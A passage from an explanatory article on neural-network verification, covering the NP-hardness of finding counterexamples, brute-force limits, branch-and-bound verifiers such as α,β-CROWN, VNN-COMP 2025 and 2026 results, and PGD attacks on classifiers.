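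| α,β-CROWN | Proof or one counterexample | 138 million parameters | Up to 150,528 | – | Limit of about 20 min | Yes, apart from rounding |

α,β-CROWN, in the bottom row, stops once it finds one counterexample, while the exact counter has to account for every input in the region. α,β-CROWN is therefore not a faster way to get the results in the other rows.

### Why a single query can be hard

In the 2017 Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers are easy to check. They proved this hardness by turning a logical formula into a network, as Marzari and colleagues did in their proof about counting.

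SAT ReLU, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, tests verifiers on networks of this kind. A formula with v variables and c clauses (the parts joined by "and") becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. The construction works like this:

- Each clause gets one neuron, such as ReLU(1 − a − b) for "a or b". With inputs of 0 and 1, it is positive only if the clause is false. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
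- Each variable gets two neurons that rule out fractions. One way to do this is to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, adds up these values.

This becomes a search for noise if every feature of the seed input is 0.5 and the noise can be up to ±0.5. Class A always scores 1, and class B scores y₁ − y₂ and wins ties. At the seed input, y₂ is positive, so the network outputs A. For B to win, y₁ must be 1 and y₂ must be 0, so the noise must push every feature to 0 or 1 in a combination that satisfies the formula.

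Every known method for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Counting the counterexamples is #P-complete and probably harder. Verification is PSPACE-hard only for quantized networks with unrealistically long numbers.

However, the worst case doesn't predict typical running times well. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. In 2026, four verifiers settled all 100 SAT ReLU formulas, which have up to 100 variables each. One of the verifiers, Vibecheck, took less than nine seconds per formula.

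### Where brute force stops working

For a small enough grid, none of this matters, because a program can simply run the network on every noise pattern. The heart-disease network has 622 parameters. Allowing one multiplication and one addition for each, a single run takes about 1,244 operations. Noise of up to ±10% on four attributes gives 194,481 patterns, so testing all of them takes

194,481 × 1,244 ≈ 242 million operations

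At a modest one billion operations per second, brute force would take 0.24 seconds. FANNet needed an average of 87,800 seconds to prove that a seed input had no counterexample on this grid, and FANNet+ needed 15 seconds. By this estimate, brute force is about 60 times faster than FANNet+ and 360,000 times faster than FANNet. It would still be faster than both if the estimate were too low by a factor of ten, and it also finds every counterexample.

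Each additional noisy feature multiplies the number of patterns by 21. The next table keeps the cost of one run fixed and compares a single processor core at one billion operations per second with a graphics card at 10 trillion:

| Noisy features | Patterns at ±10% | Processor core | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 194,481 | 0.24 s | Almost instant |
| 6 | 86 million | 1.8 min | 0.01 s |
| 8 | 38 billion | 13 hours | 5 s |
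| 9 | 794 billion | 11 days | 1.6 min |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 8 months | 35 min |
| 11 | 350 trillion | 14 years | 12 hours |
| 12 | 7.4 quadrillion | 290 years | 11 days |
| 13 | 154 quadrillion | 6,100 years | 7 months |

Brute force becomes impractical at about nine features on the processor and 12 on the graphics card. The card is 10,000 times faster but can handle only three more features.

Narrower noise lets the test handle more features. At ±1%, each feature has three possible values instead of the 21 at ±10%, and the graphics card could test 31 features in a day. Adding features slows the test more than enlarging the network does. A thousand times as many parameters would slow it down by about as much as two or three more features at ±10%.

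Every classifier result published for FANNet and FANNet+ involves only four or five noisy features, few enough that brute force could easily cover the noise bounds they checked. Image verifiers handle problems far too large for brute force.

### What makes a verifier slow

Beyond that point, a verifier has to settle large groups of noise patterns at once, and its running time depends on how many groups it needs. Methods that cut the input range into boxes are much more sensitive to the number of inputs than to the size of the network, as Boetius and colleagues' census tests showed. The same pattern appears in the 2026 competition for verifiers, where five tools settled all 32 queries in a benchmark that includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

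Methods that split on neurons are limited more by how many ReLUs the noise can switch on or off. Wider noise bounds increase this number, which is one reason Henzinger and colleagues' checker reached a result on fewer images as the bounds grew.

It is also possible to change the number of switchable ReLUs without changing the noise or what the network computes. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z is always positive, so that its output is simply z. The expression

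ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

also equals z, but if t lies within the range of z, the noise can switch both of the new neurons. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks to make more of their neurons switchable in this sense. In 2026, PyRAT settled 94 of its 120 queries and NNV settled 57, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled them all.

Training can outweigh the width of the noise. For another benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for the four CIFAR-10 networks were:

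| Noise bound | Network | Accuracy without noise | Proven robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The queries with four times as much noise timed out less often, probably because training a network to withstand more noise makes it easier to analyze. These networks are also much less accurate, and images they misclassify even without noise need no proof.

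### How current branch-and-bound verifiers work

α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bounds that it computes on a graphics card. Its name refers to two ways of tightening those bounds, and the two-feature toy network can illustrate both. At ±3% noise, the gap g is between −6 and 6, h₁ is ReLU(5 − g) and h₂ is ReLU(g). Suppose the verifier has split on h₂ and is working on the branch where g is at most 0. There h₂ is 0, so the class is correct as long as h₁ is at least 0. The verifier still computes its bounds over the whole noise range, in which g can be as high as 6.

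- **α** is the slope of the line that bounds a ReLU from below. For any slope from 0 to 1, h₁ is at least α(5 − g). A slope of 1 gives a lower limit of −1, which proves nothing. A slope of 0 gives a limit of 0, which is just enough. The verifier improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as an attack improves its noise.
- **β** brings in the condition that defines the branch. Since g is at most 0 there, adding βg to a lower bound can only reduce it if β is positive, so the result is still a valid bound. With a slope of 1 and β = 1, the bound becomes 5 − g + g = 5, which is the true minimum in this branch.

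The verifier also adds linear constraints, called cutting planes, to exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller networks, it can use mixed-integer programming, as MIPVerify does.

The order in which a verifier explores the branches matters too. A simple search takes them in the order it creates them. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* instead scores each undecided branch by

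λ · (depth / K) + (1 − λ) · (p / p_min)

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the branch's bound and p_min is a reference value for the lowest bound. Both p and p_min are negative, so a branch whose bound is further below zero gets a higher score. The weight λ balances the two parts of the score. The search favors branches with high scores but sometimes tries others in case the scores are misleading. On 552 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, the search was up to 24.7 times faster than existing verifiers.

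### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs all the tools on the same queries, using rented computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in both years. These are its results on the regular track, which contains the benchmarks chosen by at least half of the participants:

| Year | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
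| 2025 | 2,699 | 1,493 (55%) | 1,082 (40%) | 124 (5%) |
| 2026 | 3,373 | 1,982 (59%) | 1,182 (35%) | 209 (6%) |

In 2025, several hard benchmarks were in a separate extended track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 regular track included them, so the slightly higher share of unsettled queries that year doesn't mean that the tool got worse.

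NeuralSAT and PyRAT came second and third in 2025. Vibecheck came second in 2026, scoring within 3% of the winner's score. Wehbe and Bak at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The overall percentages also depend heavily on which benchmarks are large. Almost a third of the 2026 queries came from SafeNLP, which uses networks of about 4,000 parameters to classify sentences. α,β-CROWN settled all of those and 91% of the rest. Its results on individual 2026 benchmarks varied widely:

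| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarized | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
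| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformers are far smaller than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries unresolved. Transformers contain operations such as softmax that can't be split into a few straight pieces as a ReLU can. The benchmark also excludes images that were easy to verify, as do the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, so the results understate how well the tools would do on randomly chosen images.

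The perfect score on VGG-16 is impressive, but some of the queries are much easier than the network's size suggests. They range from noise on a single color value to noise on all 150,528. One color value in an ordinary 8-bit image has only 256 options, so a program could test them all.

No tool proved robustness for any of the binarized traffic-sign queries. The nine that α,β-CROWN left open may have counterexamples that nobody has found.

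Progress on ACAS Xu is easier to measure because the networks and properties have not changed. In 2017, Reluplex's proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours each. The first 45 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 results appear to test the same property. PyRAT proved each of them in less than three seconds, excluding startup time, though it ran on a machine with a modern graphics card.

In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries. This result deserves some suspicion. ACT settled 49 of 200 queries on CIFAR-100, while α,β-CROWN settled 160, and ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition deducts points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the vision-transformer benchmark's creators had excluded images on which PGD succeeded within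 1,000 restarts, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Settling a query and finding every counterexample

In the competition, "refuted" means only that a tool found one counterexample, which can take very little time. In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN refuted each of the first six violated ACAS Xu properties in less than half a second. By contrast, the exact counter took hours to measure how often a single ACAS Xu network violates property 2.

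FANNet+ is slow when there are many counterexamples, even if each query is fast, because it blocks them one at a time and repeats the query after each. If 1% of the patterns on the heart-disease grid caused errors, it would have to block 1,945 patterns. At 15 seconds per run, this would take about eight hours, compared with 0.24 seconds for brute force.

For continuous noise, NNV can describe the whole set of counterexamples to a violated property. It calculates layer by layer exactly which outputs the network can reach, then traces the unsafe ones back to the inputs. The competition doesn't test this, so NNV's results there don't show how large a network it can handle when computing the whole set.

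### Attacks on the same networks

Each step of a gradient-based attack takes about as much computation as a training step on one image, so developers who have the hardware to train a network can also attack it. VGG-16 needs about 15 billion multiplications per image because its convolutional layers reuse their weights at many positions. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so 100 steps of PGD take about a second on a graphics card that does 10 trillion operations per second. The competition allowed an average of 20 minutes for the VGG-16 proofs.

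The 2026 competition also shows how many counterexamples a basic attack can find. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which ran on a computer without a graphics card and looked for counterexamples only with PGD:

| Benchmark | Found by α,β-CROWN | Found by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 662 | 662 |
| CORA image classifiers | 127 | 126 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 35 |
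| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 34 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 |

On the first four benchmarks, PGD found 856 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 860. PGD missed a much larger share in Tjeng and colleagues' 2017 tests. But the comparison with α,β-CROWN may make PGD look better than it is, because α,β-CROWN left 91 queries on the three image benchmarks unsettled. Some of those may have hard-to-find counterexamples that both tools missed.

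PGD did worse on ACAS Xu and on the logical formulas, and it found nothing on SoundnessBench, which is designed to defeat it.
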